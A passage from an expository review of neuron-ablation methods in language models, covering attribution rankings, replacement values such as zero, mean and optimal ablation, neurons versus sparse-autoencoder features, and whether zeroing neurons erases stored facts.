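The most direct method is to zero each neuron in turn and measure the effect. This requires no approximation, but it takes one run per neuron per prompt. Dai and colleagues had 253,448 prompts, so testing every neuron in BERT on all of them would have taken over nine billion runs. For Gemma-2-2B, a single prompt requires 239,616 runs. An experimenter can do fewer runs by shortlisting neurons with a score that takes little compute and ablating only those, but this can't recover neurons that the score missed.

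Even testing every neuron individually can miss important neurons if their effects are redundant. Suppose that a model has three candidate answers, and that two neurons each add 10 to the logit of "Dublin" while all the logits are otherwise zero. Zeroing either neuron leaves the probability of "Dublin" at 99.99%, so both look unimportant. Zeroing both reduces it to 33%. Testing all pairs would reveal this, but BERT has about 679 million pairs of neurons, and larger groups are even more numerous.

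Here an approximate method can do better than an exact one. If integrated gradients raise both activations from zero together, the probability rises from 33% to almost 100%, and each neuron gets about 33 points of the credit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses the same problem for attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Its method first ablates a primary set of heads, then looks for backups among the remaining heads, whose importance may not show while the primary set is intact.

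### Comparing the methods

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of ranking units in five models with one to twelve billion parameters. A good ranking should put essential units at the top and units that can be removed harmlessly at the bottom, so they removed units from each end and measured the damage. Each unit, which they call a "neuron", is a row of any weight matrix in the attention layers or feed-forward blocks. Some of these rows are the read weights of a feed-forward neuron, and zeroing one silences that neuron. Others produce one number of a layer's output, so the results apply only indirectly to feed-forward neurons.

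The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text after 5% of the rows are removed, compared with 10.6 for the intact model. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the units that contributed.

| Ranking | Lowest-ranked 5% removed | Highest-ranked 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 101 |
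| Size of weights | 91,800 | 21,800 |
| Size of weights × size of inputs | 77,800 | 38,100 |
| Average activation | 4,175 | 715,000 |
| LRP | 71 | 611,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 653,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 12.6 | 3,260,000 |

Average activation did as well as attribution at finding rows that are essential to the model. Perplexities in the hundreds of thousands all mean that the model has collapsed, so differences between them aren't informative. But removing the rows with the weakest average activations was about as harmful as removing random ones, while removing those with the lowest integrated gradients did little harm. So a row can have a large effect even if its activations are small on average.

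This wasn't true of every model. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows with the lowest average activations left the perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while choosing the rows by integrated gradients raised it to 57. At 15%, perplexity was 680 when rows were chosen by activation and 69 when they were chosen by integrated gradients.

Better rankings take more computation. Average activation needs only forward runs and LRP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took 16 backward passes in this comparison. Repeatability alone does not show that a ranking is good. In Llama-3.1-8B, average activations from 8 texts ranked the rows almost exactly as those from 128 texts did, with a correlation of 0.994. The correlation for LRP was lower, at 0.913, but LRP was much better at identifying harmless rows.

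Eswar and colleagues also looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse more harmful requests, by contrasting harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the rows chosen by attribution raised the refusal rate for prompts about hate from 49% to over 80%, while removing those chosen by average activation lowered it to 12%. Integrated gradients did better than LRP in nearly every test on the two smallest models, but neither was consistently better on the other two.

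The two attribution methods also chose mostly different rows. Their top 1% overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet zeroing either set increased refusals. An ablation that has the expected effect therefore doesn't show that only the chosen units could produce it.

The best ranking also depends on what the experimenter replaces the chosen units' activations with. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods when replacing activations with those from another input and when replacing them with zero. Gradient methods that did well with activations from another input did much worse with zeros.

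### Neurons or features

All of these methods assume that neurons are the right units to choose from. If a model stores more facts than it has neurons, each neuron has to help store several facts, and zeroing it will affect all of them. An alternative is to ablate features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. To ablate one, the experimenter sets it to zero, rebuilds the activations from the other features and puts the result back into the model.

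*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with features on facts in Gemma 2. Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 45% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 43% in the 9-billion-parameter one. Zeroing features of the same feed-forward activations lowered it by 73% and 78%. Zeroing features of the residual stream after the feed-forward block lowered it most, by 85% and 84%. But the residual stream also contains the output of attention and earlier layers, so zeroing its features removes more than the feed-forward block's contribution.

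The features were also easier to describe. Chen, Cao and colleagues asked another language model to predict when each unit would fire. In the smaller model, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.58 for features of the feed-forward activations and 0.18 for neurons. Neurons fired on unrelated facts more than features did.

Some of the difference in the ablation results could come from the procedure. A sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce the original activations perfectly, so replacing them with a rebuilt version can itself harm the model's performance. The comparison also depends on how well the experimenters chose the neurons.

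Newer work is more favorable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used gradient-based attribution and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. By their measure, a description based on neurons needed no more units than one based on features. In a task where the model was given a city and had to name its state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state. These tasks differ from those in *The Knowledge Microscope*, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

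Neurons and learned features may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which learn features that reproduce what a feed-forward block does, and argues that many of these features are "neurons in disguise". It suggests that small groups of neurons firing together could account for other common features. If so, an experimenter could ablate such a group directly, without training another network.

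Features also depend on the autoencoder used to find them, whereas a model's neurons are the same for everyone who uses it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger autoencoders contained features that smaller ones had missed, and that features could be broken down into further parts. Two researchers with different autoencoders for the same model may therefore have no feature in common to ablate.

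## Choosing the replacement value, the token positions and the number of neurons

Most of the ablations described so far set activations to zero. An experimenter can also use another value, and the choice of value can change the conclusion about a neuron. The result also depends on which tokens the experimenter intervenes at and how many neurons they change at once.

### Six replacement values

Write a(x) for a neuron's activation on a text x, and let x₁ to xₙ be a set of reference texts. Each method replaces a(x) with a different value:

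| Method | Replacement value | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What the model does with no signal from the neuron |
| Mean | (1/n) × [a(x₁) + … + a(xₙ)] | What it does without information specific to this text |
| Resampled | a(xᵢ), with i picked at random | What it does with information from an unrelated text |
| Counterfactual | a(c), where c is a text that contrasts with x | Whether the neuron carries the difference between x and c |
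| Peak | y + ε/2, where more activations fall between y and y + ε than in any other interval of that width | What it does with the neuron at its most common level |
| Optimal | the constant a that minimizes (1/n) × [L(x₁, a) + … + L(xₙ, a)] | How well it can do without any information from the neuron |

In the last row, L(x, a) is the distance between the model's normal output on x and its output when the neuron's activation is set to a. Li and Janson (2024) introduced the method in that row in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They search for the best constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) introduced peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They suggest that a neuron has a default activation, usually near zero, and moves away from it when it detects something.

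To compare the methods on the three-neuron example, suppose that there are four reference prompts. One asks for the capital of Ireland, and three ask for the capital of France in different words. The first neuron has an activation of 2 on the Irish prompt and 0 on the French ones, so its average is 0.5. On the Irish prompt, mean ablation gives logits of

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 1, 0.5) = (1, 1, 0.5)

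and a probability of 38% for Dublin, compared with 27% under zero ablation. The next table adds the other methods. Its last column uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the four prompts. For counterfactual ablation, the contrast to the Irish prompt is a French one, and the other way round.

| Method | First neuron's activation on the Irish prompt | Dublin | Average divergence |
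|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2 | 74% | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 27% | 0.115 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 38% | 0.069 |
| Resampled | 0 (three times in four) or 2 | 27% or 74% | 0.116 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 27% | 0.235 |
| Peak | about 0 | 27% | 0.115 |
| Optimal | 1.05 | 52% | 0.049 |

This neuron's activation is never equal to its mean of 0.5 on any of the four prompts. This can happen in real models too. Pochinkov and colleagues show a neuron in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, whose activations cluster around two values, neither of them zero. The mean for such a neuron can fall between the clusters, where its activation seldom is. Resampling avoids this by using only values the neuron actually had, but the result depends on which values are drawn, so the experimenter has to average over many runs.

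The replacement value depends on the reference texts as well as the formula. If all four prompts had asked about Ireland, the first neuron's average would have been 2, and mean ablation would have changed nothing. Mean ablation removes only information that varies across the reference texts and keeps what they all share. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, because the best constant for a single prompt is the neuron's normal activation.

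Counterfactual ablation can also add a signal. The third neuron, which supports Paris, doesn't fire on the Irish prompt. Setting it to 1, its activation on the French prompt, raises Paris's logit from 0.5 to 3.5, so Paris's probability is 69% and Dublin's is 25%. This shows that the neuron can change the answer from Dublin to Paris, but not that the answer "Dublin" depends on it.

### The objection to zero

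Later layers may never have received a zero from the chosen neurons during training. If so, the unfamiliar input causes part of the damage, and that part would occur even if the neurons carried no useful information about the text. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided setting neurons to zero in their main experiments for this reason.

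The fourth neuron from the previous section shows how this could happen. It had an activation of 5 on both the Irish and the French prompt and added 1.5 to every logit. Suppose a later neuron activates by however much Dublin's running total exceeds 3, and adds that amount to Dublin's logit. Normally the total is 4, so the later neuron adds 1 and Dublin's probability is 88%. Setting the fourth neuron to zero lowers the total to 2.5, so the later neuron doesn't fire and Dublin's probability falls to 74%. Mean ablation would leave the fourth neuron at 5, so Dublin's probability would stay at 88%.

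Both results are correct. The model relies on the constant 1.5, but the constant contains no information about Ireland. The damage from zeroing is therefore relevant to whether the model needs the neuron, but not to what information the neuron carries about the prompt.

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the model was using. "Spoofing" is the effect of the replacement value itself, which can make the model process the text as if it were a different one, or can conflict with the rest of the stream and produce a state that never occurred in training. Pochinkov and colleagues make a similar distinction between lost information and added noise.

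On this view, optimal ablation gives the best estimate of deletion. Let g(a) be the average distance between the normal output and the output when the neuron is set to a constant a. If a method's replacement doesn't depend on the text, whether it is one constant or a random draw, the method's average distance is the average of g over the values it uses. That average can't be smaller than the minimum of g, which the optimal constant gives, so none of these methods can do less damage. Li and Janson conclude that any further damage comes from spoofing, because the optimal constant reveals no more about the text than the other replacements do. The argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the text. It also doesn't show that the optimal constant causes no spoofing, since every constant might cause a little.

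The objection that zeroing puts the model in an unfamiliar state is weaker for single neurons than for larger parts of a model. In the ReLU model that Geva and colleagues studied, at least half of a layer's neurons were inactive on a typical token, so zero was a neuron's most common value. An attention head's output, by contrast, is a vector that is very unlikely to be exactly zero on real text. Zeroing thousands of neurons at once can also create an unfamiliar state, even if zero is a normal value for each of them.

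Some researchers accept that zeroing puts the model in an unfamiliar state. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* describes its damaged models as a controlled stress test, which doesn't directly reveal what a component normally does. In its experiments, replacing weights with their averages gave results similar to zeroing them.

### How much the choice matters in trained models

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, ablating one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If their reasoning is right, most of the damage under the older methods came from spoofing. The ranking of components also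 depended on the method. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The choice of replacement value can also change how we judge earlier research. Other researchers had identified by hand a circuit for this task, a small set of connections that should be enough to perform it. Li and Janson searched for better circuits and tested each one by ablating everything outside it. Under the older methods, they found circuits with fewer connections whose output was 84% to 85% closer to the full model's than the handmade circuit's was, which makes the handmade circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer.

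The differences were smaller when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen units inside attention layers. Most of these units have activations spread evenly around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak are nearly the same number. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of these units ablated, it scored 51% under peak ablation, 50% under mean ablation and 48% under zero ablation. Resampling was much worse, at 18% to 27%, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which may be more unusual than ordinary sentences. No method was best in every case. In RoBERTa, peak ablation did the least damage when 50% of units were ablated, and zero ablation did the least at 90%.

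Han and colleagues compared three methods of ablating feed-forward neurons in the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They built pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as two sums with one number changed. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, then ablated them while the model did a different task. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the other problem in the pair. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when both tasks were of the same kind.

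| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three methods caused larger drops on tasks of the same kind than on others. Counterfactual ablation did the most damage throughout, while zero ablation did more than mean ablation on two kinds of task and less on the other two. Han and colleagues expected the counterfactual result because activations from the other problem push the model towards a specific wrong answer. Their choice of neurons probably contributed too. Their attribution score multiplies a neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two problems, so it estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation specifically. Choosing neurons by their estimated effect under zero ablation might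 have narrowed the gap.

In Li and Janson's experiment, by contrast, counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than the optimal constant for the median component. Their contrasting sentences replaced Mary and John with random new names. An activation from such a sentence can't directly support the wrong name in the original sentence, whereas Han and colleagues measured accuracy against the answer that the replacement supported. Counterfactual ablation can therefore be mild or severe, depending on the contrasting text.

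Zero ablation and mean ablation can even have opposite effects. In a small 2026 experiment, an independent researcher studied a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing one attention head cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggests that the head drives the feature, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. The mean came from the same repeated-word sequences used for the test, so mean ablation preserved anything the head contributed to all of them. The 57% drop may therefore reflect either an unfamiliar input created by zeroing or a contribution that mean ablation can't detect. The experiment covered only one layer of one model and ablated a head rather than neurons.

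### The case for zero

Zero ablation needs no reference texts, so two researchers who ablate the same neurons make the same intervention. A developer could also make the same change by editing the weights. For mean ablation, researchers must choose which texts to average over, and two reasonable choices can give different results.

Zero was also the steadier choice in an experiment in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026). A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train a language model towards what people prefer. Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models from six base models, with three kinds of training data and three random seeds each. They then ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activations and measured how often each model still favoured the response people had preferred, where guessing would give 50%.

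Across the 18 combinations of base model and training data, average accuracy ranged from 48% to 68% under zero ablation and from 7% to 79% under mean ablation. The reported variance was larger under mean ablation for 17 of the 18 combinations. The rest of the experiments used zero ablation.

The steadier results under zero ablation aren't necessarily more accurate. Half of the averages were within three percentage points of 50%, so the steadiness may come partly from models that had been reduced to guessing. Selecting neurons with high average activations also made the two methods as different as possible, because zero and the mean are furthest apart for those neurons. The experiment supports using zero to compare models, but the objection that zero is an unfamiliar input remains.

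### Which tokens to change

The experimenter can change a neuron's activation at every token or only at some of them. In "The capital of Ireland is", ablating a neuron only at "is" measures what it contributes at the token where the model predicts the answer. Suppose a neuron fires at "Ireland" and adds information about the capital to that token's residual stream, and attention later moves this information to "is". If the neuron doesn't fire at "is", zeroing it there has no effect, but zeroing it at every token removes the information before attention can move it.

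The choice of tokens also affects the scores used to select neurons. Han and colleagues computed these scores at the last token of the prompt, so a neuron that matters only at "Ireland" could have had a low score. Counterfactual ablation that swaps activations token by token requires two texts with the same number of tokens, so Han and colleagues discarded pairs of different lengths.

Li and Janson's work on factual recall shows how much the token position can matter, although they tested positions by restoring activations instead of ablating them. They gave GPT-2-XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and replaced the vectors for the subject's tokens with an optimal constant, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 31% to 9%. They then restored the original output of a few attention layers at particular tokens and measured how much of the lost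 probability returned.

At the last token, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 43% of it, while restoring groups of five layers centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered less than 2% on average. At the subject's tokens, restoring nine layers at a time had the largest effects at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. The same layer can therefore matter at one token and hardly at all at another. Restoring a layer shows that its output is enough to recover part of the answer, but doesn't show that the output is necessary.

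Researchers often leave neurons unchanged at the first token, as Liu and colleagues did. In many language models, attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token when no other token is relevant, and a few numbers in its stream become extremely large. Ablating the neurons that produce these numbers can disrupt the model's processing of the whole text, regardless of what those neurons do at other tokens. Skipping the first token usually loses little information, because in a model that reads from left to right it can't receive information from later tokens, and in many models it is a marker that is the same for every text. It also makes sense to exclude this token when computing the average for mean ablation, since a few extreme values could shift that average.

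### How many neurons to change together

Ablating a single neuron seldom has a large effect, because other neurons may support the same answer and later layers can partly compensate for the loss. Liu and colleagues therefore ablated all their story neurons together, and they note that testing each one separately would also have taken too much computation. Their conclusions apply to the set as a whole, and some of its neurons may contribute nothing.

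The ablated set included every neuron whose average activation had a correlation of at least 0.5 with how story-like a text was, so its size differed between models. It contained 6.9% of the neurons in GPT-2-small, 1.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. This makes the models hard to compare, because a stronger effect in GPT-2-small could come from the larger share of ablated neurons.

Repeating the ablation with larger and larger sets of neurons shows the effect of set size more clearly. Han and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using counterfactual ablation. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

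| Neurons ablated (highest scores) | Tasks of the same kind | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Ablating a hundred times as many neurons roughly tripled the damage to tasks of the same kind but increased the damage to other tasks fourteenfold. The highest-scoring neurons were the most specific, and the damage became more general with each group added. Reporting only the 5% row would make the neurons look much less specialized than the 0.05% row does.

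Tanwar and Atanasova also tried sets of several sizes and chose 10% because the effect had leveled off by that size. This is a reasonable way to find a set with a large effect, but the effect can also level off because the model's test score can't fall any further.

Larger models may need heavier interventions. *Artificial Aphasias* zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of models with about one billion parameters, which caused repetition, unclear sentences and other errors. In a model with seven billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable errors, but zeroing a quarter of the weights in the feed-forward gates of several layers at once made 41% of the responses fall into repetitive loops.

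The effect of a replacement value also depends on how many neurons are changed. If only some of the relevant neurons are changed, the stream mixes signals from two texts, and the answer may fit neither. In the three-neuron example, giving only the first neuron its French activation on the Irish prompt makes London the top answer with 45%, although neither prompt is about London. Giving the third neuron its French activation as well makes Paris the top answer with 88%, the same as on the French prompt.

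### Choosing in practice

The best combination depends on what the experimenter wants to know:

- If the question is whether the model can do without a neuron altogether, zeroing it at every token is the closest match.
- If the question is what the neuron contributes to this text in particular, mean ablation fits better. The reference texts should resemble the test prompt but have different answers.
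- Counterfactual ablation suits a narrow distinction, such as Ireland against France, if there are pairs of texts that match token by token. A large effect may mean that the replacement supports the wrong answer.
- Optimal ablation is useful when the amount of damage matters and the experimenter can afford to search for the constant. It needs varied texts, and it makes sense to test the constant on texts that played no part in the search.

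Zero and mean ablation take little computation once the neurons have been chosen, so it usually makes sense to run both. If their results differ, probably either the neurons' average contribution matters or setting the neurons to zero gives the later layers an unusual input. Ablating different numbers of neurons takes a few more runs and shows whether a result holds for only one number.

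## What happens to a stored fact when its neurons are zeroed

If zeroing a few neurons makes "Dublin" less likely after "The capital of Ireland is", the fact may be gone from the model, or it may remain but affect the output less. Researchers disagree about whether zeroing neurons can remove a single fact, partly because they measure the loss differently.

### How to tell whether a fact is gone

Most papers report the change in the probability of the correct answer. This measure picks up small effects, but even a large fall can leave the model's answer unchanged. In the three-neuron example, the logits of Dublin, London and Paris are 2.5, 1 and 0.5, which gives Dublin a probability of 74%. An ablation that lowers Dublin's logit by 1 reduces this to 51%, a relative fall of 31%. This is slightly more than the average of 29% that Dai and colleagues measured after zeroing knowledge neurons. Dublin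 is still well ahead of London, which now has 31%.

The top answer changes only when the correct answer loses more than its lead over the runner-up, which is 1.5 logits here. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so an answer can have a large lead even if its probability is modest. Suppose Dublin has 40%, the runner-up has 4%, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. Losing 2.2 logits cuts Dublin to 7% and lifts the runner-up to 6%, so a model that always picks the most likely token still answers correctly. If Dublin led London by only 36% to 35%, losing 0.05 logits would change the answer.

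The rank of the correct answer shows how far it has fallen. If Dublin drops from first place to second, the model still gives it a higher probability than almost every other word, and random sampling from the model's probabilities will still produce it some of the time. If Dublin drops to rank 15,000, it no longer has a usefully high probability.

All three measures can mislead if the experimenter tests only one prompt. An ablation may stop the model from completing "The capital of Ireland is" but not "Ireland's capital city is called". *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed two stricter tests. One swaps the two halves of a fact, and the other replaces a word with a synonym. The paper applied both to ROME, a method that replaces a fact by editing the weights of one feed-forward layer. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model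 completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

These tests were designed for edits, but they apply equally well to ablations. If a model fails to recall a fact under one wording but recalls it under another, the ablation has blocked only some of the ways the model can retrieve that fact.

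The other route to a fact can be in another language. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, suppressed and amplified knowledge neurons in two multilingual models. They divided the effect on the intended fact by the effect on an unrelated one. For Chinese facts in multilingual BERT, this ratio was 7.2 when they changed neurons shared by English and Chinese prompts, and 2.3 when they changed neurons found in one language and tested the fact in the other.

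### The case for localized storage

Dai and colleagues tried to erase four whole kinds of fact from BERT, all of which often involve personal information. For each kind, they collected the knowledge neurons of all its facts, kept the 20 that appeared most often, and set those neurons' write weights to zero. The table gives BERT's perplexity before and after.

| Erased kind of fact | Perplexity on this kind | Perplexity on other kinds |
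|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4%) |
| Place of work | 58 → 140 (+141%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10%) |

Each time, zeroing the neurons for one kind of fact harmed that kind far more than the others. On average, two facts of the same kind shared 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, which helps explain why such a small set of neurons could affect so many facts. This overlap would also make it hard to remove one person's birthplace without affecting other people's.

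It is less clear that the erasure removed the facts. If we treat 1 divided by the perplexity as a typical probability of the right answer, BERT gave the right birthplace a probability of about 0.07% before the erasure and 0.03% after it. BERT probably stored few of these birthplaces even before the erasure. For citizenship, the typical probability fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. These averages mix facts that BERT stored with facts it didn't, and they don't show how many correct answers changed. Dai and colleagues also reported no comparison with zeroing 20 random neurons.

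"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tried to replace facts, using random neurons as a control. For ten facts of each kind, the edit changed the output weights of about four knowledge neurons per fact, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The old answer was no longer the model's top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons displaced the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one. The chosen neurons therefore influenced these facts, but about half of the old answers remained the top prediction after the edit.

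In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report stronger effects from single neurons. They looked for neurons that respond to a particular person or place, regardless of what is asked about it. For each of 200 well-known names, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

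When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect. In a reverse test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average of the vectors for many names, and switched on only the neuron for the original name. On questions the model could normally answer, this put the right answer among its top five tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on the neuron for a different name.

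Multiplying an activation by −3 is a much stronger intervention than zeroing it. If a neuron adds 2 to a logit, zeroing it lowers the logit by 2, while multiplying it by −3 lowers the logit by 8, because the neuron then subtracts 6. The experiment shows that one neuron can control recall, but the model might still recall the fact if the neuron were only zeroed. The effects were also weaker in the six other models tested. An early-layer neuron that identifies Obama may only give access to facts about him stored in later layers.

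### Groups of neurons that are necessary and sufficient

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were repeatedly important together, without starting from a list of facts, and then worked out what each group did. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million texts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores for the predicted word. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to divide this network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons.

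They then tested the groups on new texts, setting activations to zero at the last token. A group had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

- Zeroing the group changes the prediction substantially, so the group is necessary.
- Zeroing all the other feed-forward neurons in these layers, except a few that matter on a large share of texts, hardly changes the prediction. The group is then sufficient within those layers.
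- Zeroing the group along with those other neurons changes the prediction substantially. Without this check, a group could look sufficient in layers that contribute nothing.

At least one group of neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the texts. In a smaller comparison, shuffling neurons between groups reduced this share from 9.9% to 2.9%. A group is "sufficient" only in a narrow sense, because attention and all the other layers keep working normally.

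One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes Llama follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Llama normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but with these neurons set to zero it ranks "crucial" higher. Llama kept most of its predictions after "an" when these six neurons and four general ones were left unchanged and the rest of the 86,016 neurons in these layers were set to zero.

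This is a rule of grammar, and few of the other groups hold facts either. Shilov and colleagues list 13 representative examples, which include choosing "is" or "are" after "there", closing a parenthesis, adding numbers and completing the phrase "each other". In one example, seven neurons help the model repeat the name "Delta" from a file called "Delta.exe" earlier in the text, but the model retrieves that name from the prompt, not from its weights. None of the 13 supplies a fact about the world, except perhaps a product such as 17 × 47.

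They also had another language model sort 5,281 groups by what they did. Of these, 42.3% dealt with common phrases and 19.5% suppressed particular words. Only 3.7% were labeled "retrieval and computation", a category that combines recalled facts with arithmetic and copying. Groups for facts are therefore at most a small share of what the method found, even though its data included 50,000 quiz questions in addition to ten million texts.

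*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* provides similar evidence for a skill, arithmetic. It identified neurons that were important for the same arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. In the late feed-forward layers, keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer and setting the others to their average activations nearly preserved performance on addition and subtraction. Ablating the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

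Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model may have neurons dedicated to a task when the task comes up often and needs a precise answer. Closing parentheses would then be more likely to have dedicated neurons than recalling the capital of Ireland. But their method also detects frequent behaviours more easily, and because it tests only the last token, it would miss neurons that act at the earlier token "Ireland".

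### The case against localized facts

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT that supports the singular words "this" and "that", and another that supports the plural "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely, much as zeroing a knowledge neuron makes the correct answer less likely. But BERT still usually picked the right word. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% in the worst of four tests, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points in the other three.

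The plural neuron also affected words that grammar doesn't restrict to plurals. Zeroing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but can come before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that calling these patterns "knowledge" is misleading.

In a 2023 evaluation by Yao and others, editing the knowledge neurons for a fact produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Getting a model to give a specific new answer is harder than getting it to stop giving the old one, so these figures don't show how often zeroing alone would change an answer. The grammar results measure this directly, but for choices about which BERT was already very confident.

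Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, conclude that individual facts can't be localized. They took 1,000 facts, had a language model reword each one four times, and looked for knowledge neurons in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. If a fact had its own neurons, the search should find the same ones for every wording. The average overlap between wordings was low, at either 27.5% or 37.3% (the paper gives both figures).

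They also found that zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the probability of the answer for 72.4% of the facts tested, while zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. This comparison counts only the direction of the change, so a fall from 50% to 49.9% counts as much as a fall from 50% to 10%, and the result isn't decisive evidence against the chosen neurons. Dai and colleagues measured the size of the fall and found a large difference between neurons chosen by attribution and those chosen by activation. The low overlap between wordings is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on a measure of the damage.

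Huang and colleagues had more success with groups of similar tasks. When they averaged attribution scores over a whole dataset of school mathematics problems, the sets of neurons they found overlapped by 96%. They take this as evidence that models localize abilities rather than single facts. But averaging over many examples makes almost any ranking more stable, so it probably explains some of the difference.

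Another criticism is that finding where a fact is stored does not necessarily show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested causal tracing, a method that disrupts the model's processing of the subject and then restores one part at a time to see which part brings the answer back. The tracing results did not indicate which feed-forward layer to edit when replacing a fact. For one variant of the task, they were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better. Huang and colleagues also found that editing many different layers of GPT-J worked about equally well.

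This result removes one argument for localized storage. A successful edit doesn't show where the model keeps a fact, as researchers had assumed, because the edit can work by adding a stronger signal somewhere else. If one layer adds 2 to Dublin's logit, an edit to another layer can make "Cork" the answer by adding 5 to Cork's logit, without removing the original contribution to Dublin. The result doesn't show that facts are spread over the whole model, since an edit in the wrong place can work even if the fact has a definite place. Zeroing avoids this problem because it adds no new answer, but it can disrupt a route to the fact instead of the fact itself.

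### A layer that adjusts answers that are already there

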